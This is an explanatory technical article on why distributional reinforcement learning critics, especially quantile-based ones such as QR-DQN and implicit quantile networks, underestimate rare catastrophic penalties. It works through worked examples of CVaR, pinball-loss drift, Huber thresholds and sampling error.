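# Why distributional reinforcement learning misjudges rare catastrophic outcomes

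## Returns, quantiles and rare penalties

Distributional reinforcement learning trains an agent to predict the whole probability distribution of its future reward, while older methods predict only the average. In principle, this lets the agent see how severe and how likely bad outcomes are, and avoid them. The predictions are weakest for outcomes that are both very bad and very rare. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) calls this combination catastrophic risk and attributes the difficulty to the scarcity of observations in the far tail of the distribution. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a speeding car. Driving faster earns more reward because the car arrives sooner, and nearly every trip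 is safe, but very rarely the road is slippery and the car crashes.

### Agents, returns and critics

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step it observes a state, such as the position and speed of the car, and picks an action, such as accelerating. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment moves to the next state. Both the reward and the next state may be random. The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which their probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives the probability of each available action in each state.

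Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 that falls a hundred steps from now counts for about 366. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a state s and an action a onward:

Z(s, a) = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The return Z is a random variable because rewards, transitions and often the policy are random. The same action in the same state can lead to a high return on one attempt and a disastrous one on another. Most reinforcement learning works with the mean of Z, written Q(s, a), and the usual goal is a policy that maximizes this mean.

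The critic is the part of an agent that predicts returns. In actor-critic methods, a separate part called the actor holds the policy, and training shifts that policy towards actions to which the critic gives high scores. Other agents have no actor and take the action with the best predicted score. In both designs the agent's behaviour depends on the critic's predictions, so a penalty missing from them has little influence on what the agent does.

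### A safe action and a risky one

Consider a state with two actions, after either of which the episode ends. The safe action always returns 9. The risky action returns 10 with probability 0.995 and −990 with probability 0.005. The second number is the penalty rate, written p: the probability that a penalty falls on one visit to a risky state and action. The mean return of the risky action is

0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × (−990) = 9.95 − 4.95 = 5.0.

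A risk-neutral agent, which compares actions only by their mean return, should therefore choose the safe action, even though the risky action gives one unit more reward on 199 visits out of 200.

The return need not end after one step, and the equation that links the returns of successive steps is what makes learning practical. For means, Bellman's equation states that the value of an action equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of whatever comes next. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, removed the expectations and studied the same relation between whole distributions:

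Z(s, a) =ᴰ R(s, a) + γZ(S′, A′)

The sign =ᴰ means "has the same distribution as", S′ is the random next state, and A′ is the action the policy picks there. To get the distribution of the return, we take the return distribution for the next state and action, scale it by γ, shift it by the reward, and mix the results over all possible rewards and next steps.

Suppose an earlier state always leads to the two-action state, with a reward of 1 on the way, γ = 0.9, and a policy that picks each action half the time. From the earlier state, the safe action gives a return of 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 with probability 0.5. The risky action gives 10 with probability 0.4975 and 1 − 891 = −890 with probability 0.0025. The catastrophe is therefore half as probable as it was in the two-action state, and discounting reduces its size to nine tenths. Each further branching between the agent and the risky action lowers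 the probability again.

Repeated exposure, by contrast, raises the share of returns that include a penalty. Somavaji NS and colleagues simulated sums over 50 steps in which each penalty subtracted 100 and every other step contributed nothing, with 10,000 sums for each of three penalty rates. As the rate fell from 5% to 1% and 0.5%, the sums concentrated at the most common value and the extreme region emptied. About 8% of such sums contain no penalty at a rate of 5%, compared with about 78% at 0.5%. For a critic, the relevant probability is therefore the share of returns that a penalty affects, which can be smaller or larger than the penalty rate of a single visit.

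For a fixed policy, the distributional Bellman equation accounts for rare penalties correctly. Bellemare and colleagues proved that applying it repeatedly to any initial guess with bounded moments makes the predicted distributions converge to the true ones. Each application multiplies the largest error over all states and actions by at most γ. The error here is the Wasserstein distance, which compares two distributions quantile by quantile. Practical learners can lose rare penalties because they represent each distribution with a few numbers and estimate probabilities from a sample.

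The guarantee is weaker when the agent also improves its policy. In a small counterexample by Bellemare and colleagues, the agent moves to a state where one action gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal probability. The gamble is better by ε on average. An error of only 2ε in the estimate is enough to make the zero-reward action look better. After one update, the agent then predicts a certain return of 0 from the preceding state instead of a gamble, and the error grows from 2ε to 1. In such cases the predicted means still converge, but the distributions may not.

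### Quantiles, value at risk and CVaR

Higher returns are better throughout, so catastrophes lie in the lower tail. The quantile at level τ is the smallest value x such that the return is at or below x with probability at least τ. For the risky action, the quantile is −990 at levels below 0.005 and 10 at levels above it. At exactly 0.005, the quantile is −990 under this definition, but *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) gives a broader definition that allows any value from −990 to 10.

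Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile of the return used as a measure of risk. The term comes from finance, where the sign is usually reversed so that a loss appears as a positive number. At the 5% level, the risky action's value at risk is 10, which is better than the safe action's 9. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) point out in *Expected Shortfall* that value at risk gives only the mildest of the worst outcomes and does not depend on how bad the others are. If the penalty grew from −990 to −99,000, the 5% quantile would still be 10.

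Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst share α of outcomes. With q(u) for the quantile at level u, its definition is

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α.

The worst 5% of the risky action's outcomes consist of the whole 0.5% of penalties and a further 4.5% of ordinary returns, so

CVaR(5%) = (0.005 × (−990) + 0.045 × 10) / 0.05 = −4.5 / 0.05 = −90.

Acerbi and Tasche's formula averages the worst 5% of outcomes by counting only as much of the probability at the 5% quantile as is needed to bring the total to 5%. For continuous distributions, this equals the average of all returns at or below the quantile. Here, however, the 5% quantile is 10 and no return is higher, so that simpler average includes every outcome and gives the ordinary mean of 5. The correction matters for rewards with occasional large penalties because they produce distributions like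 this one, with much of the probability at a single return.

| Action | Mean | 5% quantile (VaR) | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Risky | 5 | 10 | −90 |

A risk-averse agent that maximises CVaR should also choose the safe action, by a far wider margin than the risk-neutral agent. It should make the same choice at levels other than 5%, because the CVaR of the risky action is −990 for α up to 0.005 and 10 − 5/α beyond that, which never exceeds 5.

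Risk-neutral and risk-averse agents should choose differently only when penalties are even rarer. If the penalty rate is p and nothing else changes, the mean of the risky action is 10 − 1,000p, and its CVaR at 5% is 10 − 20,000p as long as p is at most 5%. The two actions have equal means when one visit in 1,000 brings a penalty, and equal CVaRs when one in 20,000 does. Between those rates, a risk-neutral agent should take the risk and a risk-averse agent should refuse it, so the risk-averse agent needs a critic that accounts for events up to twenty times rarer.

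Sign conventions differ between fields. Somavaji NS and colleagues follow the extreme-value literature and negate rewards, which moves the dangerous tail to the right, so their 0.95 quantile is the negative of the return's 0.05 quantile. Finance papers also tend to use confidence levels, where 95% corresponds to α = 5%. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2002), Acerbi and Tasche show that expected shortfall, another common term, is the same as CVaR except for the sign difference between a loss and a return.

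### Randomness and ignorance

The spread of a return distribution describes randomness in the world, usually called aleatoric uncertainty. Bellemare and colleagues state explicitly that it does not measure uncertainty about the environment, which is epistemic and which more data would remove. An agent that has taken the risky action a million times, and knows the penalty rate almost exactly, still can't predict whether it will incur the penalty the next time.

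A distributional critic represents the randomness in returns but, unless its designers add something further, not the agent's uncertainty about how those returns are distributed. Among agents that have taken the risky action 100 times, about 61% have seen no penalty. A critic that fits these penalty-free visits predicts a return of 10 with no spread, which makes an inadequately tested action look certain. A narrow predicted distribution can mean that outcomes hardly vary, or that the agent has not yet seen them vary.

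### How risk-averse agents came to use quantiles

The idea of modelling the whole distribution of returns is almost as old as Bellman's equation. Bellemare and colleagues cite work by Jaquette in 1973, Sobel in 1982 and White in 1988, and algorithms by Morimura and colleagues in 2010 that used the distribution to handle risk. In 2017 they argued more broadly that learning the distribution improves reinforcement learning even when only the mean return matters. Their algorithm, C51, reached state-of-the-art scores on a number of Atari 2600 games while still choosing actions by their mean return.

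C51 learns probabilities for a fixed set of return values, so its designer has to guess in advance the range in which returns will fall. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) instead fixes the probabilities and learns the return values. Its quantile critic has N values, or atoms, each with weight 1/N. Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, describe this approach as a standard paradigm of the field, with uses that include guiding high-altitude balloons and controlling robots.

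The representation is convenient for risk-averse agents because CVaR at 5% is the average of the lowest 5% of the atoms. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DSAC*, list this link to risk measures as an advantage of quantiles, along with not needing a preset range. They built an actor-critic agent that can optimise CVaR or several other risk measures. Such measures are useful because the mean can hide risk. Jiang, Hu and Peng (2023), in *Quantile-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning using Two-Timescale Policy Gradient Algorithms*, compare two portfolios with the same mean return but very different 10% quantiles. An investor who looked only at the mean could not tell which was more likely to end in bankruptcy.

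A distributional critic also uses data more efficiently, because it can learn from every step of every trajectory, including the uneventful ones. The common alternative is to run the policy many times and update it directly from the worst results. Luo and Delage explain that at α = 5%, this method discards 95% of the trajectories it collects.

The agent in the example may still pick the risky action because of its learning rule, its number of quantiles, its sample or the way it ranks actions. Quantile critics learn by minimising the pinball loss, an asymmetric absolute error, so their updates depend on how often returns fall below an atom rather than on how far below they fall. If the critic has only a few dozen atoms, each represents a probability several times that of the penalty, and −990 may not appear among them. The sample may contain no penalty, or too few for a stable estimate. Pérez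 Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, note that estimation gets harder as the confidence level rises, because fewer observations bear on the estimate. They use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates tails from the largest observed values. Even with a perfect distribution, an agent that ranked actions by their 5% quantile would compare 10 with 9 and take the risky action every time.

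## How a quantile critic learns from samples

For the risky action, every atom at a level below 0.005 should have the value −990. The critic has to learn this from sampled returns, nearly all of which are 10, by moving each atom slightly after every sample.

### The pinball loss

The direction of each move comes from the pinball loss. For an atom with value θ at quantile level τ, and a sampled return y, the loss is

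τ(y − θ) if y is at or above θ, and (1 − τ)(θ − y) if y is below θ.

At τ = 0.5, errors in both directions have equal weight, and the best value for θ is the median. At τ = 0.0025, the loss for an atom one unit above a return is 399 times the loss for an atom one unit below it, so the best value for θ lies above very few of the returns.

Raising θ slightly brings it closer to the returns above it and takes it further from those below. If F(θ) is the probability of a return below θ, the expected loss changes at the rate

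(1 − τ)F(θ) − τ(1 − F(θ)) = F(θ) − τ.

As θ increases, the expected loss therefore falls while F(θ) is less than τ and rises once F(θ) exceeds τ, so its minimum is at the τ-quantile. For the risky action and τ = 0.0025, the expected loss is 4.99 with the atom at 10 and 2.49 with the atom at −990, and it changes linearly between them. The minimum is at −990, which is the correct value for this quantile.

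The critic does not know F, but a single sample is enough for an unbiased estimate of the slope. Stepping against that slope gives the update

θ ← θ + a(τ − 1[y < θ]),

where a is now the step size and not an action, and 1[y < θ] equals 1 if the return fell below the atom and 0 otherwise. The atom rises by τa after a return at or above it and falls by (1 − τ)a after a return below it. These moves cancel out on average when a share τ of returns lies below the atom.

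The pinball loss avoids a bias that can arise when a critic learns by minimising the Wasserstein distance to samples. Convergence proofs for distributional methods rely on the Wasserstein distance, but *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* contains a proof that minimising it to small samples can lead to the wrong distribution.

### One bootstrapped update

A full return takes many steps to unfold, and most critics do not wait for it. They use bootstrapping, which means that they train a prediction towards the reward plus their own prediction for the next state. For a critic with N atoms per state and action, one update has four steps:

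1. The agent acts and records the reward r and the next state.
2. The agent's policy picks an action for the next state, and the critic looks up its N atoms for that pair.
3. The critic multiplies each of these atoms by γ and adds r, which gives N targets.
4. The critic compares each atom of the original state and action with all N targets, and moves it by a times the difference between its level and the share of targets below it.

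The levels are the midpoints of N equal slices of probability, so atom i has the level (2i − 1)/(2N). *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* shows that quantiles at these levels form the closest N-atom approximation to a distribution in 1-Wasserstein distance, the average gap between two quantile functions.

Suppose a critic has four atoms, the reward is 1 and γ = 0.9. If the atoms for the next state are 0, 5, 10 and 10, the targets are 1, 5.5, 10 and 10. If the atoms being updated are 6, 7, 8 and 9, half of the targets lie below each one.

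| Level | Current value | Share of targets below | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 6 | 0.5 | −0.375a |
| 0.375 | 7 | 0.5 | −0.125a |
| 0.625 | 8 | 0.5 | +0.125a |
| 0.875 | 9 | 0.5 | +0.375a |

The atoms spread out towards the wider distribution of the targets. If the 0 among the next state's atoms were −990 instead, the lowest target would drop from 1 to −890. That target was already below all four atoms, so every share and every move in the table would stay the same.

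*The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (Rowland, Tang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the update depends on the signs of the errors and not on their magnitudes, so its size is bounded. Bootstrapping also means that a later penalty does not directly affect an earlier state's atoms. These can only follow the atoms of the next state, so a catastrophe missing from the later prediction is missing from the earlier targets too.

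### From QR-DQN to quantile actor-critics

QR-DQN, the algorithm introduced in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, applies this update in a neural network. It builds on DQN, a network that takes an Atari game's screen as input and outputs a mean return for each action. QR-DQN instead outputs N atoms per action, at fixed levels. It replaces DQN's loss with a quantile loss summed over all pairs of atoms and targets, and uses the Adam optimiser. It still picks the action with the highest mean return, both when it plays and when it forms targets. Its designers tried 10, 50, 100 and 200 atoms on five games and chose 200. With 200 atoms, QR-DQN reached a median of 211% of the human score over 57 games, compared with 178% for C51 and 79% for DQN.

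The same paper tested whether the rule learns the correct distribution in a small two-room grid with random gusts of wind. The distribution predicted by a 32-atom critic approached that of 1,000 simulated returns. However, the only reward was 1, given at the goal, so every return lay between 0 and 1 and no atom had to move far.

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed set of levels with an implicit quantile network, which takes any level τ as an input and outputs the quantile at that level. Each update draws one random set of levels for the predictions and another for the targets, and compares all pairs as before. The accuracy of the distribution therefore depends on the network's size and the amount of training rather than on a preset number of outputs. The design also makes risk-averse choices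 easy. To rank actions by CVaR at 5%, the agent draws levels between 0 and 0.05 and averages the resulting quantiles.

Training still concentrates on ordinary outcomes, because uniformly drawn levels rarely land in the far tail. An update that draws 64 levels has about a 27% chance of including at least one below 0.005. For the risky action, the network also has to fit a jump of 1,000 units at level 0.005, with 99.5% of the training levels above it.

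QR-DQN and implicit quantile networks both search through a short list of actions, which is impossible when actions are continuous, such as steering angles. Actor-critics leave the choice to the actor. The DSAC algorithm of Ma and colleagues combines a quantile critic with soft actor-critic, which gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions random (the entropy of the policy). The return that the critic predicts includes this bonus, and the actor maximises a chosen risk measure of the return together with the bonus. RAAC (risk-averse actor-critic) pairs an implicit quantile critic with an actor that maximises a risk measure such as CVaR. Both algorithms still learn the quantiles by quantile regression, but they change how the quantiles are used afterwards.

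More recent designs also retain it. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) separates safety costs from rewards and trains an implicit quantile network on the costs alone. Because the update moves each atom separately, a lower quantile can end up above a higher one. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) lists variants that enforce the correct order, as well as a 2025 network that learns both quantiles and expectiles, their counterparts for squared errors.

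### Why large penalties take longer to learn

The effect of bounded steps on learning about rare penalties is easiest to calculate for a tabular critic, which stores each atom as a separate number. With 200 atoms, as in QR-DQN, the lowest has level 0.0025. These atoms can represent the risky action's returns exactly, with the lowest at −990 and the other 199 at 10, for a mean of 5. Suppose all 200 start at 10, as they would after a long run of visits without a penalty. The figures below come from applying the update rule by hand, not from a published experiment.

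Each penalty lowers the bottom atom by 0.9975a, and each ordinary return raises it by 0.0025a. An average run of 200 visits contains one penalty and 199 ordinary returns, for a net fall of 0.5a. The atom therefore drifts down by only 0.0025a per visit. It has to travel 1,000 units, which takes

1,000 / 0.0025a = 400,000/a visits.

With a = 1, that is 400,000 visits and about 2,000 penalties. With a = 0.1, it is 4 million visits and 20,000 penalties.

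The atom drifts at the same speed whatever the size of the penalty, so worse catastrophes take longer to learn. A penalty that brought the return down to −20 would lower the atom by 0.9975a each time it occurred, just as a return of −990 does, but the atom would reach −20 after 12,000/a visits. It would need about 40 million/a visits to reach a return of −99,000.

The speed depends on the penalty rate p, because the drift is the step size a times the difference between p and the atom's level. At a penalty rate of 0.003, the drift is 0.0005a and the atom takes 2 million/a visits to reach the penalty. If the rate is below the lowest atom's level, the drift is upwards and more training doesn't help. A critic of this kind needs more atoms to learn a penalty that rare, because its lowest level is 1/(2N).

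An agent can start to choose correctly well before its critic has learned the right distribution. The predicted mean of the risky action drops below the safe action's 9 once the lowest atom falls below −190, which takes about 80,000/a visits. CVaR at 5% depends only on the ten lowest atoms and drops below 9 once the lowest one falls below 0, which takes about 4,000/a visits. A risk-averse agent would therefore switch to the safe action after a twentieth as many visits as a risk-neutral one, although its critic would still place the worst outcome near 0 instead of −990.

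A critic that learns only the mean responds to a rare penalty faster than an extreme quantile estimate does, but its estimate is noisier. Its estimate V follows the rule V ← V + a(y − V), so each step is proportional to the error. With V = 10 and a = 0.01, the first penalty moves the estimate to 0, which makes the safe action look better. The estimate then rises slowly, taking about 230 penalty-free visits to exceed 9 again. In the long run it fluctuates around the correct value of 5, with a standard deviation of about 5.

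The step size a is a fraction of the error for a mean but an amount of return for a quantile, so a designer could set it to 100. The lowest atom would then need only 4,000 visits, but an atom near the median would jump by about 50 units after every return. Such a critic could hardly distinguish a return of 10 from a return of 9. Dividing all rewards by 1,000 would not help, because the difference between those two returns would shrink along with the penalty. The difficulty comes from the size of the penalty relative to the small differences that the critic must also resolve.

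### What the convergence proofs cover

Bounded steps are often an advantage because they keep a single extreme reward from moving a quantile critic's estimates far. Rowland and colleagues compared mean returns estimated from 128 quantiles with those from the standard rule for means in nine small problems. After 1,000 updates, the quantile method had the lower error in the problems with the heaviest tails, while the standard rule was far better in the fully deterministic problem. However, the heaviest-tailed rewards in these tests followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, under which fewer than 1% of rewards exceed 5, and the tests included nothing like a rare return a thousand units away from all the others.

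*An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) proves that quantile temporal-difference learning converges for any rewards with finite means, even if their variance is infinite. The proof also allows step sizes to shrink more slowly than the usual proofs for mean estimates do. Both are possible because no single update can be very large.

An estimate that converges in the limit can still take a very long time to approach its target. If the step size shrinks as 1/t, where t is the number of visits, the total drift of the lowest atom grows only with the logarithm of t. After a billion visits, the atom has moved by about 0.05 units on average. If the step size shrinks as one over the square root of t, the atom takes about 40 billion visits to move the required 1,000 units.

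*A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives error bounds for finite runs. With a constant step size, the influence of the starting values decays exponentially until the error reaches a floor proportional to the square root of the step size. Smaller steps lower this floor but slow the approach to it. Near the target, the guaranteed rate of approach is inversely proportional to the number of atoms, so the bound is weaker for 200 atoms than for 20. According to the analysis, extreme atoms move slowly because the pull towards their targets is weaker, and steadily because their updates fluctuate less.

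These bounds assume that rewards have a positive probability density throughout their range. An isolated penalty violates this assumption, because no returns fall between −990 and 10. The expected update to an atom in that gap is small and stays the same size however far the atom is from its target. The analysis also assumes that every state is updated at every iteration, while a real agent updates only the states it visits or replays from memory.

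### Adaptive optimisers and shared networks

The figure of 400,000/a visits does not apply directly to a deep network. Adam scales each step by dividing a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. For the atom at level 0.0025, with one sample per update, the average gradient is 0.0025 and the root mean square is about 0.07. The typical step is therefore about 0.035 times the learning rate, or 14 times the drift under the plain rule. But at QR-DQN's learning rate of 0.00005, a single stored number would still need more than 500 million updates to travel 1,000 units. A network's output moves faster because it sums the contributions of many weights that change together.

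Replaying stored experience also shortens the wait. Agents such as QR-DQN and DSAC train repeatedly on past transitions, so one recorded penalty can contribute to many updates. But uniform replay doesn't change the balance between penalties and ordinary returns, so the quantile estimates still move in the same direction and at the same average speed per update. Replay also cannot add new tail outcomes, and the precision of tail estimates depends on how often these occur in the data, as Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) note in *Variance Control for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*.

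Because the network shares weights across states, a penalty in one state can lower the predictions for similar states that the agent has never visited, which a table cannot do. But the lowest atom shares its hidden layers with 199 others that should stay at 10, and the same layers also produce the predictions for states that carry no risk. Updates for these can undo the small changes that penalties cause. Keswani and colleagues found that the quantile critic is sensitive to this general kind of disturbance. They trained their reward critics with an optimiser that adds random noise to the weights, but the same noise destabilised the cost critic and made its CVaR estimates inaccurate. They went back to AdamW, a close relative of Adam, for that critic.

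### The Huber threshold

Most deep quantile critics use a modified pinball loss in which large errors can count for more. The pinball loss has a kink at zero, so an atom takes full-sized steps even when it is almost at its target. The designers of QR-DQN suspected that this could limit the performance of neural networks, and smoothed the loss near zero with the Huber function. With u = y − θ for the error and κ for a threshold, the Huber function is

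L(u) = u²/2 if |u| ≤ κ, and κ(|u| − κ/2) otherwise.

The quantile Huber loss multiplies L(u), the Huber loss of the error u, by τ when the return is above the atom and by 1 − τ when it is below. When the error is within the threshold κ, the atom's step is proportional to the error. Beyond κ, the step stays constant at κ times the pinball step. QR-DQN uses κ = 1, and κ = 0 denotes the ordinary pinball loss. Smoothing modestly raised the median score on the Atari games, from 199% of the human score to 211%.

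The smoothed loss no longer has its minimum exactly at the quantile. When an error is smaller than the threshold κ, its size affects the step, so where the atom settles depends on the sizes of these errors as well as on how many samples fall above and below it. With a very large κ, the critic learns expectiles instead of quantiles. The table shows the effect on the tabular critic for the risky action, calculated by finding where the upward and downward steps balance.

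| κ | Final value of lowest atom | Mean of the 200 atoms | Downward drift per visit at −490 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pinball) | −990 | 5.0 | 0.0025a |
| 1 | −989.5 | 5.0 | 0.0025a |
| 100 | −940 | 3.1 | 0.25a |
| 1,000 | −657 | −12 | 1.25a |

At κ = 1 the bias is negligible, but the atom moves no faster than under the pinball loss. At κ = 1,000 it moves hundreds of times faster but settles a third of the way short of its target. The other atoms are now too low. The second settles at −389 instead of 10, and CVaR at 5% comes out at −224 instead of −90.

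This bias makes the agent more cautious about catastrophes, but it can also make the agent reject risks worth taking. If the penalty occurred only once in 2,000 visits, the risky action would have a mean of 9.5, and a risk-neutral agent should prefer it to the safe action's 9. The critic with κ = 1,000 would estimate the risky action's mean at about 7.

The gain in speed depends on the implementation. Dabney and colleagues divide the quantile Huber loss by κ, which returns the steps for large errors to their pinball size and cancels most of the acceleration. Adam would also cancel most of it for an atom stored as a single number, because it rescales the gradient. In a shared network, a higher κ still changes the relative influence of different samples. An error of 1,000 affects the weights no more than an error of 1 when κ = 1, but a thousand times as much when κ = 1,000.

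Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *GAINS* for a higher threshold κ on these grounds. Their robots receive +10 for completing a task and −1 for a safety violation or for behaviour that makes a human operator step in. They think κ = 1 suits frequent rewards of about one unit but caps the most informative errors too early when rewards are large and rare. They set κ to 10, matching the success reward, so that errors of up to 10 units count in proportion to their size.

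Zhang and colleagues tested the change by removing it from their agent in a simulated box-arranging task, with three training runs per version. The success rate fell by 30.7%, but the agent also had fewer safety violations. They attribute both effects to the weaker signal from the rare success reward, which left the agent too cautious to finish the task.

The same reasoning predicts that an agent facing a rare, large penalty would instead become too bold, because a threshold of 1 would cap the penalty's influence and leave the small everyday rewards at full strength. The experiment did not test this case, since its penalties were only one unit in size and its large, rare outcome was a reward for success.

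## Estimating tail quantiles from few observed penalties

A critic with 200 equally weighted atoms can represent a penalty that occurs on one visit in 200, because each atom stands for 0.5% of outcomes. But the critic must still estimate the penalty's frequency and size from recorded visits, which may include only a handful of penalties. The calculations below ignore the learning rule's slow updates and assume that the critic fits its recorded returns exactly, so all of the error comes from the sample.

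### Penalties that have not occurred yet

If a penalty occurs independently with probability p on each visit, the chance of seeing no penalty in n visits is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.005, 200 visits produce one penalty on average, but 37% of agents see none in that many visits. An agent needs 598 visits for a 95% chance of seeing at least one penalty, and 919 for a 99% chance.

For small p, an agent needs about 3/p visits for a 95% chance of seeing at least one penalty. Conversely, after n visits without a penalty, it can rule out only penalty rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. A thousand clean visits are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, at which the risky action's mean return is 7, below the safe action's 9. The two actions have equal means at a rate of one in 1,000, and ruling out higher rates takes about 3,000 clean visits. For an agent that maximises CVaR at 5%, the break-even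 rate is one in 20,000, so it needs about 60,000 clean visits.

A few penalties are not enough for a good estimate of their frequency either. If each visit incurs a penalty with probability p, the rate estimated from n visits has a relative standard error of about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of penalties. Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 penalties, or 20,000 visits at p = 0.005.

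### The accuracy of a sample quantile

When returns vary smoothly, a standard formula gives the accuracy of an estimated quantile. For n independent returns, the estimate at level τ is approximately normal in large samples, with variance

τ(1 − τ) / (n f²),

where f is the probability density of the return at the true quantile. The numerator comes from counting. The share of sampled returns that fall below the true quantile averages τ and has variance τ(1 − τ)/n. The density converts an error in this share into an error in the return. If each unit of return near the quantile holds 1% of the probability, an error of one percentage point moves the estimate by one unit. If each unit holds only 0.01%, the same error moves it by 100 units.

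Somavaji NS and colleagues quote this formula and remark that the variance falls as τ approaches 0 or 1, which is misleading on its own because the density usually falls towards the ends of a distribution and is squared in the formula. They do add that a low density at the quantile raises the variance.

Consider returns whose shortfall below some best value follows an exponential distribution with mean b. At level τ, the density is τ/b, so the variance is b²(1 − τ)/(nτ). It grows roughly as 1/τ towards the lower tail. A Pareto tail, in which the probability of a shortfall greater than x is x to the power −k, is heavier. Its variance is

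(1 − τ) / (n k² τ^(1 + 2/k)),

which for k = 2 grows roughly as 1/τ². The variance does shrink at extreme levels if the density stays high right up to a hard edge, as in a uniform distribution. The table gives the standard error at three levels as a multiple of the standard error at the median. The last level belongs to the lowest of 200 atoms.

| Distribution of returns | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.0025 |
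|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Exponential lower tail | 1 | 4.4 | 20 |
| Pareto lower tail, k = 2 | 1 | 14 | 282 |

To estimate the lowest atom as accurately as the median, an agent would need about 400 times as many returns with the exponential tail and about 80,000 times as many with the Pareto tail.

### Rare clusters of bad returns

Many catastrophes vary in severity. A car that skids may scrape a barrier or hit a lorry. Suppose that bad returns occur with probability p and follow a normal distribution around −990 with standard deviation s, far below the ordinary returns. Half of the bad returns lie below the centre of this cluster, so the centre is the quantile at level p/2. The density there is p/(s√(2π)), and the formula gives

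variance ≈ (p/2) / (n × p²/(2πs²)) = πs²/(np).

Halving the penalty rate therefore doubles the variance. With p = 0.005, s = 50 and 20,000 visits, the expected number of penalties is 100 and the standard error is about 9 units. Halving p raises the standard error to about 12.5, and the agent needs 40,000 visits to bring it back to about 9.

Half of this variance comes from differences in the sizes of the penalties, and half from differences in how many penalties each sample contains. In a sample with more penalties than expected, level p/2 covers a smaller share of them, so the estimate falls in the lower part of the cluster.

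The doubling applies only to an estimate that follows the centre of the cluster as penalties become rarer, whereas an atom's level is fixed. If the penalty rate drops from 0.005 to 0.0025, the atom at level 0.0025 moves from the centre of the cluster to its upper edge. Almost no returns fall in the wide gap above that edge, so the density there is close to zero and the formula gives a very large variance.

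### Isolated returns

In the two-action example, the risky action returns either −990 or 10. These returns have no density, so the formula does not apply. The estimated quantile is either correct or wrong by 1,000 units.

After 200 visits, a critic with 200 atoms that fits its data exactly has one atom for each recorded return. Penalties make up only 0.5% of returns, so the correct value is −990 for the atom at level 0.0025 and 10 for the atom at level 0.0075. The first atom equals the lowest recorded return, so it misses the catastrophe whenever the sample contains no penalty, which happens 37% of the time. The second equals the second-lowest return, so it is wrongly set to −990 whenever the sample contains two or more penalties, which happens 26% of the time.

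With 2,000 visits, the two error rates fall to about 3% and 8%. They fall more slowly for levels close to the penalty rate. At a level of exactly 0.005, the estimate is −990 about half of the time and 10 the other half, even in very large samples.

The mean and CVaR depend on how many atoms are at −990. After 200 visits, the possible estimates for the risky action are as follows.

| Penalties seen | Probability | Estimated mean | Estimated CVaR at 5% |
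|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 37% | 5 | −90 |
| 2 | 18% | 0 | −190 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −5 or lower | −290 or lower |

The correct values are 5 and −90. Both the risk-neutral and the risk-averse agent choose the risky action in the first row and the safe action in all the others. Maximising CVaR gives no extra protection here, because no risk measure calculated from a sample can reflect a penalty that the sample doesn't contain.

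### Why learned quantiles tend to be too optimistic

These errors can go in either direction. A critic that generalises across many states also has a systematic error. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, studied how often new outcomes fall at or below an upper quantile learned by minimising the pinball loss. At level α, the share should be α. They proved that for a linear model with d inputs, trained on n examples, it is approximately

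α − (α − 1/2) d/n

when both numbers are large and d/n is small. With ten examples per input, a learned 90% quantile covers only about 86% of new outcomes. The result also holds for lower quantiles by symmetry, so about 14% of returns would fall below a learned 10% quantile. Bad returns would then be more frequent than the critic's prediction implies.

The bias comes mainly from errors in the estimated coefficients, and it appears even when the model has the correct form. Suppose the true lower quantile is −10 in two states, and the model estimates −5 in one and −15 in the other. The errors average to zero, but across the two states returns fall below the estimates more often than they should, because returns are denser between −10 and −5 than between −15 and −10.

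At level 0.0025 with 100 examples per input, the formula predicts that about 0.75% of returns fall below the learned quantile, three times the intended 0.25%. This is only a rough estimate, because Bai and colleagues simulated levels only up to 98%, and at 90% and 95% the simple formula was accurate only for small d/n.

Neural networks did worse than linear models. On six real datasets, at a nominal level of 90%, the linear models covered between 88.6% and 90.1% of test outcomes. Networks with 64 units per layer covered between 76.5% and 88.8%, and networks with 512 units between 63.1% and 87.7%. When only the last layer of the larger networks was trained, coverage rose to between 87.9% and 89.6%, which suggests that their coverage had been low because they could fit noise. For linear models with more parameters than examples, the paper shows that training can drive coverage to about 50%,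 whatever the nominal level.

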